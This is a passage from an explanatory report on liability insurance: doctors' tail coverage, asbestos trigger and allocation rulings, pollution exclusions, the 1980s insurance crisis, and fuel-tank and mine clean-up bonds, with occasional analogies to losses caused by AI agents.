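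Some insurers provide free tail coverage to doctors who retire. TMLT's *Tail coverage* describes the terms of a Texas insurer that charges nothing if the doctor is at least 50, has held its policies continuously for five years and retires completely from medicine. It also waives the charge if the doctor dies or has to retire because of a medical disability. The insurer presumably recovers the cost through everyone's annual premiums. In the worked example, spreading a tail price of 140 over a thirty-year career would add less than 5 a year. An insurer could not spread the cost this way for a doctor who stayed a single year and paid 30, and the five-year condition excludes such doctors.

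### Unpaid tails and failed insurers

A doctor who drops a claims-made policy without buying tail coverage or finding a new insurer to cover the earlier work must pay any later claim personally, which few could afford. In Washington State, about a fifth of the claims paid between 2020 and 2024 cost $1 million or more.

Even with a policy in force, a claim can fail because of how the doctor reported it. The insurer St. Paul once sued a doctor, Theodore Torsch, and three of his patients, as Judge Dyer recounted in a federal appeal. The company wanted a ruling that it owed nothing because Torsch had not given it proper notice of the patients' claims.

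The two kinds of policy also leave different gaps when an insurer fails. In the worked example, an occurrence insurer that collapsed after five years would leave the doctor with 140 of unreported claims that the doctor had already paid to insure. A claims-made insurer would not have charged for those claims, so the doctor could use the next premium to buy cover elsewhere, if a new company accepted the old retroactive date. A doctor who had already retired and bought a tail would be as exposed as one with an occurrence policy. Claims already reported are at risk under either policy because they take time to settle. The MPL Association's *Time to Resolution* (2022) reports an average of 4.6 years from incident to closed claim.

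Every American state has a guaranty fund that pays part of what a failed insurer owed. These funds generally protect only the customers of "admitted" insurers, which are those the state licenses. In Washington State, admitted insurers collected 95.4% of malpractice premiums in 2000 but only 45.1% in 2024. The rest went to companies outside the state's licensing system and to risk retention groups, which are insurers owned by their policyholders.

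### What states required

States did more to make tails available than to make them affordable. McManus reports that in most states St. Paul had to guarantee the availability of a tail before the regulator would approve its claims-made policy. The guarantee did not require departing doctors to buy one. The run-off rule for English solicitors is stricter because it requires the closing firm to buy cover. Some American doctors face similar pressure indirectly. Chelle Law notes that licensing boards may ask for proof of a tail, and hospitals may ask for it before they let a doctor practise there.

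States also set up pools, called joint underwriting associations, to insure doctors who could not find cover elsewhere. GAO counted ten of them in 1983. In Indiana, a doctor bought basic insurance of $100,000 per claim, and a state fund paid awards above that amount. GAO's *Medical Malpractice* describes the fund's solvency as a concern in the 1980s. The fund did not replace missing tail coverage for late claims, because a doctor had to hold basic insurance or prove an ability to pay to take part.

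### Who bears the cost of a wrong forecast

The best argument for claims-made insurance is that without it St. Paul might have left the market, as other insurers already had. An occurrence policy is better for a patient than a claims-made policy with no tail, but only if an insurer will sell one and survives long enough to pay. Claims-made cover also gives doctors a reason to report problems sooner, because the insurer owes nothing until it hears about the claim. St. Paul assumed that reports would arrive about two months earlier after the switch to claims-made policies. Marker and Mohl concede that nobody could test this, since nobody knew when the same claims would have arrived under occurrence policies.

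Malpractice insurance stayed expensive after the change. According to GAO, its total cost to doctors and hospitals rose from $2.5 billion in 1983 to $4.7 billion in 1985, about a decade after St. Paul's switch. Claims-made pricing lets the insurer correct its mistakes sooner, at the policyholder's expense, but it can't prevent claims or reduce awards. When costs rise by $30 a year instead of the expected $20, an occurrence insurer absorbs a $150 shortfall on the policy it has already sold, while a claims-made insurer loses $50 in the first year and then raises its premium.

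A doctor who stays in practice can try to recover the increase through fees, but one who is leaving has no future fees and faces the whole cost of the tail at once. If that doctor doesn't buy it, patients whose injuries haven't been discovered yet bear the loss. They had no part in the decision and may not learn about it until they try to claim.

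## Asbestos and the old policies that paid decades later

More than nine in ten of the malpractice claims in GAO's sample arrived within three years of the injury. Asbestos claims take far longer because the cancers usually appear twenty to fifty years after a worker first breathes the dust. American manufacturers put this fibrous, heat-resistant mineral into insulation, cement, paint and tiles for much of the twentieth century. By the time the workers fell ill, many of those companies had stopped making the products and had changed insurers several times. The litigation has involved about 700,000 claimants and more than 8,000 defendants, and much of the money has come from occurrence policies that expired long before anyone sued.

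### Why claimants needed the old policies

The lawsuits multiplied after 1973, when a federal appeals court held in *Borel* that manufacturers were liable for failing to warn insulation workers of the danger. Each manufacturer whose product had contributed to a worker's disease owed all of the damages, so workers typically sued many companies at once. Forty-Eight Insulations made asbestos products from 1923 to 1970. The company faced 251 suits when a trial court ruled on its insurance in 1978 and more than 1,370 by the summer of 1979, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Insurance Co. of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations, Inc.* (1980).

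Owens-Illinois sold Kaylo, an insulation containing about 15% asbestos, for only ten years, from 1948 to 1958. But by 1991 the company had settled 43,000 injury suits and faced more than 90,000 others, with 1,700 new ones being filed each month, according to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Owens-Illinois, Inc. v. United Insurance* (1994).

New insurance could not pay for these claims. The D.C. Circuit's *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981) dates the end of adequate asbestos cover to about 1976, when the danger had become widely known. The manufacturers' older occurrence policies could still pay. If they had relied on claims-made policies instead, no insurer would have covered a suit that a worker filed in 1980.

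Forty-Eight's 1955 policy paid at most $100,000 for one injured person and $300,000 in total, and covered only injuries from an "accident". In June 1962 its insurer switched to the broader term "occurrence", which included continuous or repeated exposure to harmful conditions. The Sixth Circuit took the change as strong evidence that the insurance industry had meant to cover diseases that develop slowly, though it accepted that the industry had not foreseen how many people would claim.

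### When a slow injury happens

Courts had to decide when a worker with a slow disease was injured before they could tell which policies had to pay. Insurers tended to favour dates outside their own coverage periods. Aetna, which insured Owens-Illinois from 1963 to 1977, argued that the insurer at the time the disease appeared should pay. As claims mounted, more of the diseases had appeared after 1977. The later insurers then argued that the injury had happened when the workers breathed the asbestos dust, before their own policies began.

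The Sixth Circuit dated the injury from exposure. Doctors had testified that scarring starts soon after the first fibres reach the lungs and gets worse as the worker breathes in more. The court held that this scarring was already "bodily injury" under the policies. Every insurer from the years of exposure therefore owed a share of the costs in proportion to its years of coverage, and Forty-Eight owed the share for any years when it had no insurance. An insurer could avoid paying for a year by proving that the worker had not breathed Forty-Eight's asbestos that year, for example because he wore an effective respirator. A medical hearing for each worker might have produced a more exact date, but all the parties opposed this because thousands of hearings would have cost too much.

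Two years later, the First Circuit's *Eagle-Picher Industries, Inc. v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1982) reached the opposite conclusion on very similar wording. The court held that the injury happens when the disease shows itself, or "manifests", and that the insurer of that year pays. The body gets rid of some fibres before they do any damage, and one expert testified that more than 90% of city dwellers have some scarring from asbestos, though few of them would call themselves injured. The court chose the date when a doctor could reasonably have diagnosed the disease, even if the patient did not see one until later.

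Both courts also relied on the principle that doubts about a policy's meaning should favour the policyholder, but it led them to different conclusions. Forty-Eight had been buying insurance since 1955, so it gained from an early date. Eagle-Picher had no insurance until 1968, after most of the harmful exposure had taken place, so it gained from a late one.

Keene, another insulation manufacturer, had held policies from 1961 to 1980. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that a company buys insurance to be certain it will not have to pay for injuries it could not have known about. Counting only exposure would leave a new policy without cover for diseases already developing unseen in people who had breathed the dust earlier, while counting only manifestation would let insurers stop selling cover when the first cases appeared and leave the manufacturer to pay for thousands more. The court therefore held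 that the injury continues from the first exposure until the disease manifests, and that every policy in force during that time must cover it. Lawyers call this the continuous trigger. Coverage Opinions' *Happy 40th B-day To Keene* describes it as the way policyholders could use long-expired insurance.

Courts had less trouble with the worker's deadline for suing. Most counted the limitation period from when the disease manifested, because otherwise a worker could lose the right to sue before having any symptoms, as happened to some asbestos victims under European time limits. The Sixth Circuit saw no contradiction in using an early date for insurance and a late one for the lawsuit. Using the late date for both would have preserved the worker's claim but, in Forty-Eight's case, removed the insurance that could pay it.

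### One worker's claim under each rule

In an invented case, a pipe fitter breathes dust from one manufacturer's insulation from the start of 1955 to the end of 1965. His disease becomes apparent in 1980, and a court awards him $286,000. The manufacturer had no insurance until 1960. Insurer A covered it from 1960 to 1969 with a limit of $2 million a year, and insurer B from 1970 to 1976 with a limit of $4 million a year. From 1977 no insurer would sell it cover for asbestos.

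The exposure rule spreads the bill over the eleven years of exposure, at $26,000 a year. Insurer A covered six of those years and pays $156,000. The manufacturer pays $130,000 for the five years before it bought insurance. Insurer B pays nothing, because the worker had left the job before its first policy began.

Under the manifestation rule, the injury happens in 1980, when the manufacturer has no cover, so it must pay the whole $286,000 itself. If a doctor could have diagnosed the disease in 1976, insurer B would owe everything instead.

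The continuous trigger brings in every policy from 1960 to 1976 but doesn't settle how to divide the bill. The insurers had promised to pay "all sums" that the manufacturer became legally obliged to pay. The D.C. Circuit took this literally, so the manufacturer can pick one policy and collect the full $286,000 from that insurer, which can then ask the other insurer for a contribution. If the two share equally, each pays $143,000.

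The alternative is to divide the bill pro rata (in proportion), most simply by years. The disease developed over 26 calendar years, from 1955 to 1980, but the New Jersey judges thought it fair to charge a company only for years when it had chosen to go without insurance. IRMI's *Allocation of Damages for Ongoing Losses over Multiple Policies* cites a later federal ruling that made the same exception for years when cover was unavailable. Excluding the last four years, when the manufacturer could not get cover, leaves 22 years at $13,000 each. Insurer A pays $130,000 for ten years, insurer B $91,000 for seven, and the manufacturer $65,000 for five.

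The New Jersey court, however, proposed giving more weight to years with larger policies, because companies had bought more coverage as they became aware of the danger. It would multiply each insurer's years by its policy limits. For years without insurance, a court-appointed expert would have to estimate how much risk the company had kept. If the expert puts this at $1 million a year in the pipe fitter's case, the weights are 5 for the manufacturer, 20 for insurer A and 28 for insurer B. The last row of the table shows the result, rounded to the nearest thousand.

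| Rule | Manufacturer pays | Insurer A pays | Insurer B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, by years of exposure | $130,000 | $156,000 | $0 |
| Manifestation | $286,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Continuous, "all sums" | $0 | $143,000 | $143,000 |
| Continuous, by years | $65,000 | $130,000 | $91,000 |
| Continuous, by years and limits | $27,000 | $108,000 | $151,000 |

The pipe fitter is entitled to $286,000 in every row. The choice of rule affects him only if the manufacturer can't pay its part.

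### The argument over uninsured years

Judge Wald, who agreed with much of the *Keene* decision, could not see why a manufacturer that had chosen to go without insurance should expect to pay nothing for those years. The Sixth Circuit had already objected that a company with one year of insurance out of twenty should not get the same legal defence as one insured for all twenty.

The majority in *Keene* answered that each policy promised full payment and that none provided for a reduction when part of the injury fell outside its dates. It also reasoned that a company took a risk by skipping years, because the fewer years it insured, the more likely it was to face a claim that no policy covered. For each injury, the court let a company collect only up to the limit of one policy, even if it had paid for several.

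The New Jersey court thought the wording could not settle the matter. The insurers had argued that they owed only for the part of an injury that fell within the policy period, but if a car crash in 1994 leads to paralysis two years later, the 1994 insurer pays for the paralysis too. The manufacturer's reading seemed no better to the judges, who doubted that anyone could have worked out the full damages from asbestos in any single year of a slow disease. They chose pro rata division mainly because a company that expects to pay for its uninsured years has a reason to buy insurance, which would leave more money for victims.

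The judges admitted they were not sure this would work. It can only influence a company that suspects the danger while insurers will still cover it, and the asbestos manufacturers had made their choices decades before. For a worker whose employer's supplier has gone bankrupt, "all sums" is clearly the safer rule, at least until the policies reach their limits. Aetna had reportedly paid its full limits for 1963 to 1977 by the time of the New Jersey ruling. When the total is fixed, paying one worker's claim in full leaves less for people who fall ill later. The court thought pro rata division might just spread the same insurance over more cases.

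Owens-Illinois and its insurers also disputed the number of occurrences. Owens-Illinois had to pay the first $250,000 of each occurrence, and the vast majority of its individual claims were for less than that. If every sick worker had counted as a separate occurrence, the insurers would have owed almost nothing, regardless of the dates. The lower courts instead treated the manufacture and sale of Kaylo as one occurrence, with a single deductible for each policy period. The same question could arise if one faulty AI model caused thousands of small losses.

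Owens-Illinois sued its insurers in November 1984, and ten years later the state's highest court sent the case back for a specialist to work out the shares. The evidence suggested that in some years the company's defence had cost more than the claims. Insurers have changed their wording since then. In a 2025 opinion from the New Jersey Courts, an insurer argued that a clause in its policy excluded any damage that began before the policy did. If a court enforces such a clause, the continuous trigger cannot make that policy cover the earlier damage.

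### Bankruptcies and trusts

Most of the 25 biggest American asbestos manufacturers, including Forty-Eight and Eagle-Picher, had gone bankrupt by the early 1990s. By 2017, at least 100 companies had gone bankrupt wholly or partly because of asbestos. American bankruptcy law allows such a company to reorganise and set up a trust, which takes over its asbestos claims and pays them with money from the company and its insurers.

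A trust has to divide a limited fund among people who are ill now and people who will fall ill decades later. It assigns a value to each type of disease and then pays only a percentage of that value, commonly between 10% and 30%. At those rates, a family with a claim valued at $100,000 would receive between $10,000 and $30,000.

Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos manufacturer, had one of the earliest and best-known trusts. The trust first paid claims in full, but within a few years it ran short of money and stopped paying. When it resumed, it paid a small percentage of each claim's value, and it later reduced that percentage. People who claimed early received far more than people with the same disease who claimed later. Trusts now have a representative for future claimants, and the representative must agree to any major decision.

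The 26 largest trusts paid about 2.4 million claims, worth $10.9 billion, up to 2008. The average was only about $4,500 per claim, although many people claimed from several trusts and most did not have cancer. At ten trusts that published a breakdown for 2007 and 2008, non-malignant conditions made up 86% of the claims and accounted for 37% of the money paid.

With the manufacturer bankrupt, the trigger rule makes a large difference to the pipe fitter. Suppose the manufacturer's trust pays 20% of what the manufacturer owes, and the two insurers pay him their shares in full. Under the manifestation rule, he gets $57,200. Under the continuous trigger with division by years, he gets $234,000, of which $221,000 comes from the insurers and $13,000 from the trust. In practice, insurers often settle with the trust instead of paying him directly, and the trust shares the money among all its claimants,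 so he could get much less.

### The search for lost policies

A policy from 1960 is useful only if somebody can prove that it existed and what it covered. Companies had little reason to keep expired policies, and some had since merged, moved or closed. Old policies became so valuable that a new trade, called insurance archaeology, grew up to look for them. When searchers can't find the policy itself, they look for secondary evidence, which insurers sometimes accept, such as payment records, letters from brokers or certificates that the company sent to its customers.

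Even the leading cases have gaps in the record. The Sixth Circuit could say only that Forty-Eight was "apparently" self-insured before 1955, by which time it had been making asbestos products for 32 years. The New Jersey court doubted that anyone could still find exact exposure dates for the workers who had sued Owens-Illinois, and it told the specialist to use a rough estimate of the company's risk between 1948 and 1963.

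Claimants also have to show which products contained the asbestos they breathed, and a building worker might handle dozens of companies' products in a thirty-year career. Lawyers reconstruct the exposure from employment, military and social security records. Those records survive because public bodies and employers had other reasons to keep them, whereas nobody has another reason to keep an invoicing agent's logs.

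### Lloyd's and the claims nobody had reported

"Incurred but not reported" claims, which caused trouble in malpractice insurance, were much harder to reserve for with asbestos. Insurers in the 1960s would have had to estimate how many workers would fall ill in the 1980s and 1990s and how much courts would award them.

The consequences were particularly severe at Lloyd's of London, a market where separate groups of investors called syndicates insure risks. London underwriters had covered American asbestos companies, including Eagle-Picher, whose largest losses they insured for several years in the 1970s. Each syndicate formed for a single year, usually with much the same members as the year before. After three years it closed its accounts by paying a later year's members to take over any remaining claims. The members of 1984, for example, would close their year at the end of 1986 and pass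 its future claims to the members of 1985. The price equaled the reserve, including the estimate for unreported claims.

This worked as long as the estimates were right. If they were too low, later members had to make up the difference after earlier ones had already taken their profits. Because each year's members passed their old claims on to the next year's, a member who joined in the 1980s could be liable for policies that a syndicate had sold decades earlier. In the 1990s, the surge in asbestos and pollution claims showed that the payments from each year to the next had been far too small. Many members were private individuals with unlimited liability, and some faced ruin.

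Lloyd's eventually moved its old liabilities into a separate company, Equitas, so that the market could keep trading without them. Claimants under the old policies still had somebody to pay them, but they now depended on Equitas having enough money.

### A cost that insurers kept underestimating

Insurers' estimates of the eventual cost have kept rising long after the danger became common knowledge. AM Best, an agency that rates insurers, raised its estimate of American insurers' total asbestos losses from $75 billion to $85 billion, according to Insurance Insider's *AM Best*. It later raised the estimate another 18%, to $100 billion, according to Out-Law News' *US insurers' expected asbestos liability to increase, says agency*. These figures exclude what insurers can recover from their reinsurers. Analysts have put the full cost of American asbestos litigation, including what manufacturers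 themselves pay, at $200 billion to $275 billion.

AM Best's *Best's Special Report* kept the $100 billion estimate using data to the end of 2024, when insurers held $14.5 billion in asbestos reserves, 2.2% less than a year earlier. But their recorded losses for the year rose 37.3% to $1.5 billion, the highest figure in five years. S&P's figures, in PropertyCasualty360 (2025), are somewhat lower, at $12.37 billion in reserves and $1.27 billion in new losses, but show the same pattern. S&P also found that insurers paid out $1.49 billion in 2024. At that rate, the reserves it counted would last about eight years. AM Best gives a similar period for asbestos and pollution reserves together. Claims could continue beyond then, since insurers may have to add to their reserves again, as they have often done before.

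Long delay alone would not have made asbestos uninsurable. At 5% interest, an insurer that had known in 1955 that it would owe $286,000 in 1980 could have covered the debt by setting aside about $84,000. The insurers' mistake was to charge for ordinary accidents when they were also covering thousands of cases of slow-developing disease. Some of this was avoidable because, as the Sixth Circuit pointed out, doctors had understood the cause of asbestosis since at least the 1930s. The legal side was harder to predict. *Borel* was decided in 1973, too late for insurers to reprice the policies they had sold in the 1950s and 1960s.

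From the mid-1970s, insurers stopped covering asbestos in new policies, about a decade before the wider liability insurance crisis of 1985–86. The old occurrence policies kept paying for workers who had already breathed the dust. An insurer that sold the same kind of policy for an AI agent today would take a similar legal risk, because no court has yet decided who is liable for an agent's acts.

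## Pollution clean-up and the insurers' withdrawal

The asbestos insurers misjudged how courts would apply the existing law of negligence and product liability. With hazardous waste, Congress created a new liability after many of the relevant policies had already expired. The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, known as CERCLA or Superfund, became law in December 1980 and made companies pay to clean up old waste sites. The Asheville residents relied on it in the CTS case.

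### A new liability for old waste

*Cleaning Up the Environmental Liability Insurance Mess* (Abraham, 1993) says that those who may have to pay are a site's past and present owners and operators, some of the transporters, and any company whose waste ended up there. Their liability is strict, so the government does not have to prove carelessness. It is also retroactive, so it covers waste disposed of decades before 1980. Unless the harm can be divided, liability is joint and several, so the government can collect the whole cost from any one of the companies. The few defences are for acts of God, acts of war and certain acts of unconnected third parties.

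In an invented case, five factories send equal amounts of chemical waste to the same dump between 1965 and 1974. The chemicals mix and seep into the ground. In 1985 the government demands $30 million for the clean-up, roughly the average Abraham gives for a site on the national priority list. Four of the factories have closed, so the fifth owes the full $30 million, though it sent only a fifth of the waste. An insurer that covered this factory in 1970 could not have priced in the new statute or the other four going out of business. But its policy covered property damage during 1970, and the waste was already damaging the ground that year.

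Real companies made the same argument. They claimed under general liability policies they had been buying for decades. The insurers refused to pay, and many of the companies sued. One company might face clean-up costs at dozens or even hundreds of sites. Its suit could involve every insurer that had covered it over ten, twenty or thirty years, with a dozen or more in each year because companies bought their cover in layers. The priority list had more than 1,200 sites by then, and Abraham cites estimates of several hundred billion dollars for all clean-up liability, federal and state.

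Insurers paid pollution claims slowly at first. GAO's *Superfund Pollution Claims* (1992) reports that ten insurers paid about $11 million between 1982 and 1986, and that thirteen paid about $144 million over the next five years. An earlier survey, in GAO's *Issues Surrounding Insurance Availability* (1987), found 382 pollution claims that insurers had closed with a payment in 1985. The payments averaged $33,040 among the claims for which insurers gave a figure. About 11,900 other claims were still open at the end of that year, and the insurers said these could be much more expensive.

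### Courts divide over "sudden and accidental"

Many of these disputes depended on the meaning of "sudden". In the early 1970s insurers had added a pollution exclusion to the standard general liability policy, with an exception for releases that were "sudden and accidental". The exception clearly covers a tank that bursts one afternoon, but it is less clear whether it covers a drum that rusts through and drips for ten years. If "sudden" means "unexpected", the policy covers the drip as long as the company did not foresee it, but if it means "abrupt", the policy does not.

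Policyholders could point out that "sudden" has both meanings, and that doubts favour the buyer, as in the asbestos cases. But on their reading "sudden" adds nothing, because "accidental" already means unexpected. PropertyCasualty360's *A Discourse on the Pollution Exclusion* (2023) quotes a judge who was not persuaded: "I cannot wrench the words sudden and accidental to mean gradual and accidental."

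Abraham counted six states, including Georgia, where "sudden" meant unexpected, and five, including Ohio, where it meant abrupt. The Law Gazette reported that Florida's supreme court split four to three when it ruled on the question in July 1993. Most courts eventually decided that the word refers to time, according to IRMI's entry on *sudden and accidental*. Until then, two companies with identical policies and leaks could get opposite rulings in different states. Courts also disagreed about whether clean-up costs counted as "damages". They did in California but not in Maine.

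New Jersey took a third position. In *Morton International, Inc. v. General Accident Insurance Co. of America* (1993), the state's Supreme Court agreed that "sudden" meant abrupt but refused to enforce the exclusion as written, because the industry had misled state regulators about how much cover the exclusion removed. The phrase was still in dispute decades later, when Allstate relied on the words "sudden and accidental" to refuse a homeowner's claim for oil that had leaked into the soil, and the case went to the New Jersey Appellate Division.

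### What insurers changed in 1985 and 1986

In 1986, the insurance industry introduced a new standard form without the "sudden and accidental" exception, leaving what lawyers call the absolute pollution exclusion. Companies that wanted pollution cover then had to buy it separately. Insurers have since written similar exclusions for AI.

The industry also introduced a claims-made version of the general liability policy, alongside a revised occurrence version. The claims-made version met serious opposition from buyers because it moved much of the long-term risk onto them, according to Abraham's earlier article, *Making Sense of the Liability Insurance Crisis*. Priest, in *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis*, described claims-made policies as "now-universal" in commercial liability, but this seems overstated. Logue (1996), in *Toward a Tax-Based Explanation of the Liability Insurance Crisis*, calls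 the change only an attempt.

Specialist pollution policies were even stricter. Environmental Expert's *The new environmental insurance products* describes a "double trigger", under which the policyholder had to both receive the claim and report it to the insurer within the same policy period. The only cover for claims received or reported later was a limited optional extension.

Large American companies turned to new insurers in Bermuda, such as ACE and XL, whose standard policy became known as the Bermuda Form. Under this form, the policy in force when the policyholder gives notice of an occurrence also covers later claims from that occurrence. Many similar losses can be combined into one occurrence. Suppose the bookkeeping firm had a policy like this that covered financial losses, and discovered in June 2029 that its agent had misdirected payments for forty customers. It could report the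 error once, and the 2029 policy would cover claims that customers made in 2032. But the policy would not cover the error if it ended before the firm discovered it. Bermuda insurers also excluded asbestos and pollution.

### Higher prices and less cover

Logue reports that premiums in the main liability lines rose by hundreds of percent within months, and in some cases by thousands. The two premiums below come from Time's *Insurance Shock*, and the other examples come from Priest. Journalists tend to choose striking cases, so these are not typical increases.

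| Buyer | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California Rapid Transit District | Annual premium | $67,000 | $3.2 million |
| Blue Island, Illinois | Premiums | $175,000 | $435,000 |
| Hartford, Connecticut | Amount of cover | $31 million | $4 million |
| Mississauga, Ontario | Amount of cover, at double the premium | $15 million | $7 million |
| Baton Rouge, Louisiana | Deductible | $100,000 | $500,000 |

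Some buyers could not get insurance at any price. In parts of the country, nurse-midwives, day-care centres and bars had no cover for months in 1986. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that one insurer was about to stop covering 6,500 local lawyers for malpractice.

Pollution cover almost disappeared. More than 100,000 American companies produced or handled hazardous substances, but GAO found in 1987 that only one insurance organisation was actively marketing pollution policies. It had a few hundred customers and would sell at most $12.5 million of cover a year. Federal rules required hazardous-waste facilities to show that they could pay for harm to others. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988) reports that about two-thirds of land disposal facilities used insurance for this between 1982 and 1984. By 1986 most relied on a financial test, using their own assets as evidence that they could pay.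 People harmed by the waste would then depend on the company still being solvent when the harm came to light.

### Three explanations for the crisis

Priest argued that the expansion of liability left insurers unable to separate safe customers from dangerous ones. Higher lawsuit costs alone would not explain the withdrawal, because greater legal risk should make companies want more insurance. Suppose five companies each cause $10,000 of claims a year and five others each cause $90,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge each of them $50,000. The safer five leave and pay their own claims, and the price for the rest rises to $90,000. In Priest's view, insurers reduced limits and raised deductibles to keep their safer customers, and stopped selling when that failed.

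This could explain why prices jumped so suddenly once customers began to leave. But as Logue points out, it does not explain why they began to leave in 1985, when courts had been expanding liability since the 1960s. The Justice Department's simpler version, that premiums rose because lawsuits and awards had grown, has the same problem. Priest himself thought they had grown far too little to explain why premiums multiplied within months.

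The economist Ralph Winter tried to explain why insurance prices move in cycles. Insurers need capital behind their policies, and raising new capital costs more than keeping past profits, so after heavy losses they sell less cover and charge more until they have rebuilt their funds. *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows* (2014) sets out this mechanism. In *The Liability Insurance Market* (1991), Winter claimed that uncertainty and unequal information could fully explain the market's swings. But Harrington and Danzon note in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets* (1994) that Winter's own data for the early and mid-1980s did not match what a capital shortage should produce. They did find signs of reckless pricing before the crisis. The insurers that later had to raise their estimates of 1980–82 claims the most had also tended to grow fastest, which suggests that they had won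 business by charging too little.

Falling interest rates were also part of the cycle. Until about 1983, insurers could lose money on claims and make it back by investing premiums. Abraham estimated that they then lost an extra return of three to five percent a year on money they held for six to eight years. At five percent, $100 grows to about $148 in eight years, so this loss could justify a price increase of at most about 50 percent.

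Abraham attributed much of the rest to uncertainty about future law. Under Superfund, a company's bill depended on what other companies had dumped and whether they could still pay. Courts had also read old policies to cover things that insurers had never meant to insure. In his account, insurers lost confidence in their forecasts and added a charge for legal surprises. European reinsurers cut back their American cover in late 1984, partly out of the same concern. Abraham admitted that nobody could verify this explanation without knowing what the people who set the prices were thinking. Logue adds that insurers had a tax reason to enlarge their reserves before the 1986 reform cut the corporate rate, which might help explain the timing.

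The cycle probably explains much of the general price spike, some of which soon eased. By 1987, midwives and day-care centres were finding insurers again. But general liability policies still did not cover pollution a quarter of a century later, according to ASTSWMO's *Guide to Tank Insurance* (2011), which state waste officials wrote for tank owners. A temporary shortage of capital cannot explain an exclusion that lasts that long. Uncertainty about the law and the difficulty of telling a clean site from one that is already leaking explain it better.

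### A compulsory six-month tail for fuel tanks

Insurers were withdrawing just as the federal government began to require owners of underground fuel tanks to prove that they could pay for leaks. GAO's *Insuring Underground Petroleum Tanks* found only one substantial tank insurer in early 1988. Another had stopped in July 1987, and at least six more had left the market or become inactive. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not want to discourage the remaining insurers, so it let them write most of their own terms. But it did require a tail, and under 40 CFR 280.97 a claims-made policy must accept claims that the owner reports within six months after the policy is cancelled or not renewed. Like other tails, this one does not cover leaks that begin after the policy ends.

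Suppose a pipe begins to leak in October 2009 and the policy ends on 1 January 2010. The owner has stopped selling fuel and does not buy another policy. The tail, the extra period for reporting claims, ends on 1 July 2010. In 2013 the owner digs up the tank and finds contaminated soil, three years too late to claim. This is realistic because people often discover a leak only when they remove the tank, as EPA (2011) observes in a study of tank insurance.

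A slow leak can take more than six months to show itself, but owners can test for one within that time. The state officials' guide suggests that owners who lose their cover have the site tested before the tail ends. A soil test in May 2010 would have found the leak while the insurer still had to pay. This is only advice, however, and tests can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and some policies exclude that cost. The bookkeeping firm could similarly check its agent's past payments against suppliers' records before its tail expired.

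Most insurers complied with the rule. EPA examined 25 policies from twelve insurers and found that 22 included the six-month tail. The other three offered an extension of up to three years for an extra premium. Owners had more trouble with the retroactive date. One policy covered a tank from 1961, but only for leaks that began after 2 August 2002. Insurers told EPA that one of their main reasons for refusing claims was that the contamination dated from before the policy's start or retroactive date. They also said that some owners had chosen a later date to save money.

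It is also hard to prove when a slow leak began. In one dispute, the insurer argued that contamination discovered in 2010 dated from before 2000, and offered 35% of the clean-up costs. Leaks also usually become more likely as a tank gets older. According to the guide, some insurers would not take on tanks over 20 years old or renew cover for those over 26.

EPA could not establish how often claims failed, because none of the four large insurers it approached supplied data. The best figures came from a survey of Michigan tank owners, about twenty of whom had claimed on their insurance. Insurers had paid ten claims in full, refused seven and partly refused three. Reasons for refusal included late claims and leaks discovered outside the policy period. Only 62 of 556 owners replied, so the survey is better evidence of why claims fail than of how often they do.

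### The state tank funds

Congress let states set up public funds that owners could use in place of insurance, and almost every state did, according to North Carolina DEQ, the state's environmental department. EPA's *Financial Responsibility* reports that owners in these funds generally paid $100 to $250 a year per tank. Private insurance for a site with three to five modern tanks cost about $1,000 to $1,500. After about fifteen insurers had entered the market, GAO's *Underground Petroleum Storage Tank Owners' Ability to Comply* still expected that many small firms would have to rely on state funds.

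A fund that collects money every year can pay for a leak that surfaces late, if its rules allow the claim, because it does not have to match each leak to an old policy. One owner in EPA's study faced a clean-up costing more than $1 million and recovered much of it from the state fund. He asked his insurer for the balance in 2006 and was still waiting for a proper reply in 2010.

Public funds can end too. Michigan created one in 1988 and financed it with a fee of seven-eighths of a cent per gallon of fuel. The state repealed the programme in 1995 but kept collecting the fee, according to the Michigan Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board (2013). In the 2009 survey, 43 of the 62 owners who replied were relying on private insurance.

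## Clean-up bonds for mines and oil wells

American regulators of mines and oil wells rely mainly on bonds rather than on public funds like those for fuel tanks. The bonds put the money in place before digging starts.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a coal company must file its bond after the regulator approves its application but before it receives the permit. The regulator sets the amount at roughly what it would have to spend to restore the land. If the company doesn't restore the land as the federal surface mining law requires, the regulator takes the money and hires someone else to do it. The bond pays only for restoration, so a neighbour who has lost a crop cannot claim on it.

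Most companies buy a surety bond rather than hand over cash. A financial company, the surety, promises to pay the regulator if the mine operator defaults, so the regulator also depends on the surety staying solvent. *Reclamation Bonds* (Early and Gorton, 2022) cites a 2017 GAO survey in which regulators held about $10.2 billion for coal clean-up, $7.8 billion of it in surety bonds.

### How a coal company gets its bond back

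The U.S. Code's *Release of performance bonds or deposits* lets the regulator release a coal mine's clean-up bond in stages if the work is satisfactory. If the bond is $1 million, the company can recover $600,000 once it has filled in the pit, reshaped the ground and controlled the drainage. It can recover more once plants are growing, but the regulator keeps the last part until the vegetation has survived for five years, or ten in dry regions. That period starts after the last seeding or fertilising, so a company whose grass dies in the fourth year generally has to replant and start again.

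North Dakota releases the money more slowly (Welch 2021, *North Dakota's Bond Release Verification Requirements*). On the same bond, the company would get $400,000 after grading and another $200,000 after spreading the topsoil and subsoil. The state can release more once plants are established, but it must keep enough to pay an outside contractor to replant the land and manage it during the ten-year period. The company gets the rest only when it has met all its obligations.

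Under both schedules, release of the bond depends on results as well as a date. Bryan (2021) lists the federal standards for successful revegetation alongside the release rules, and a company that left the ground bare for ten years would not get its bond back. When a company applies for release, it must also describe the results of its work in a newspaper notice, according to the federal surface mining office (OSMRE, 1991). Illinois also requires notice to the municipality and county by certified mail (Illinois General Assembly, *Title 62*). These notices give neighbours a chance to report damage while there is still money to repair it.

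The bookkeeping firm in the invoicing case got its deposit back without having to pass any such test. If the release had depended on checking the agent's payments against suppliers' own records, the firm could have found the false bank details first.

### Acid drainage that appears late

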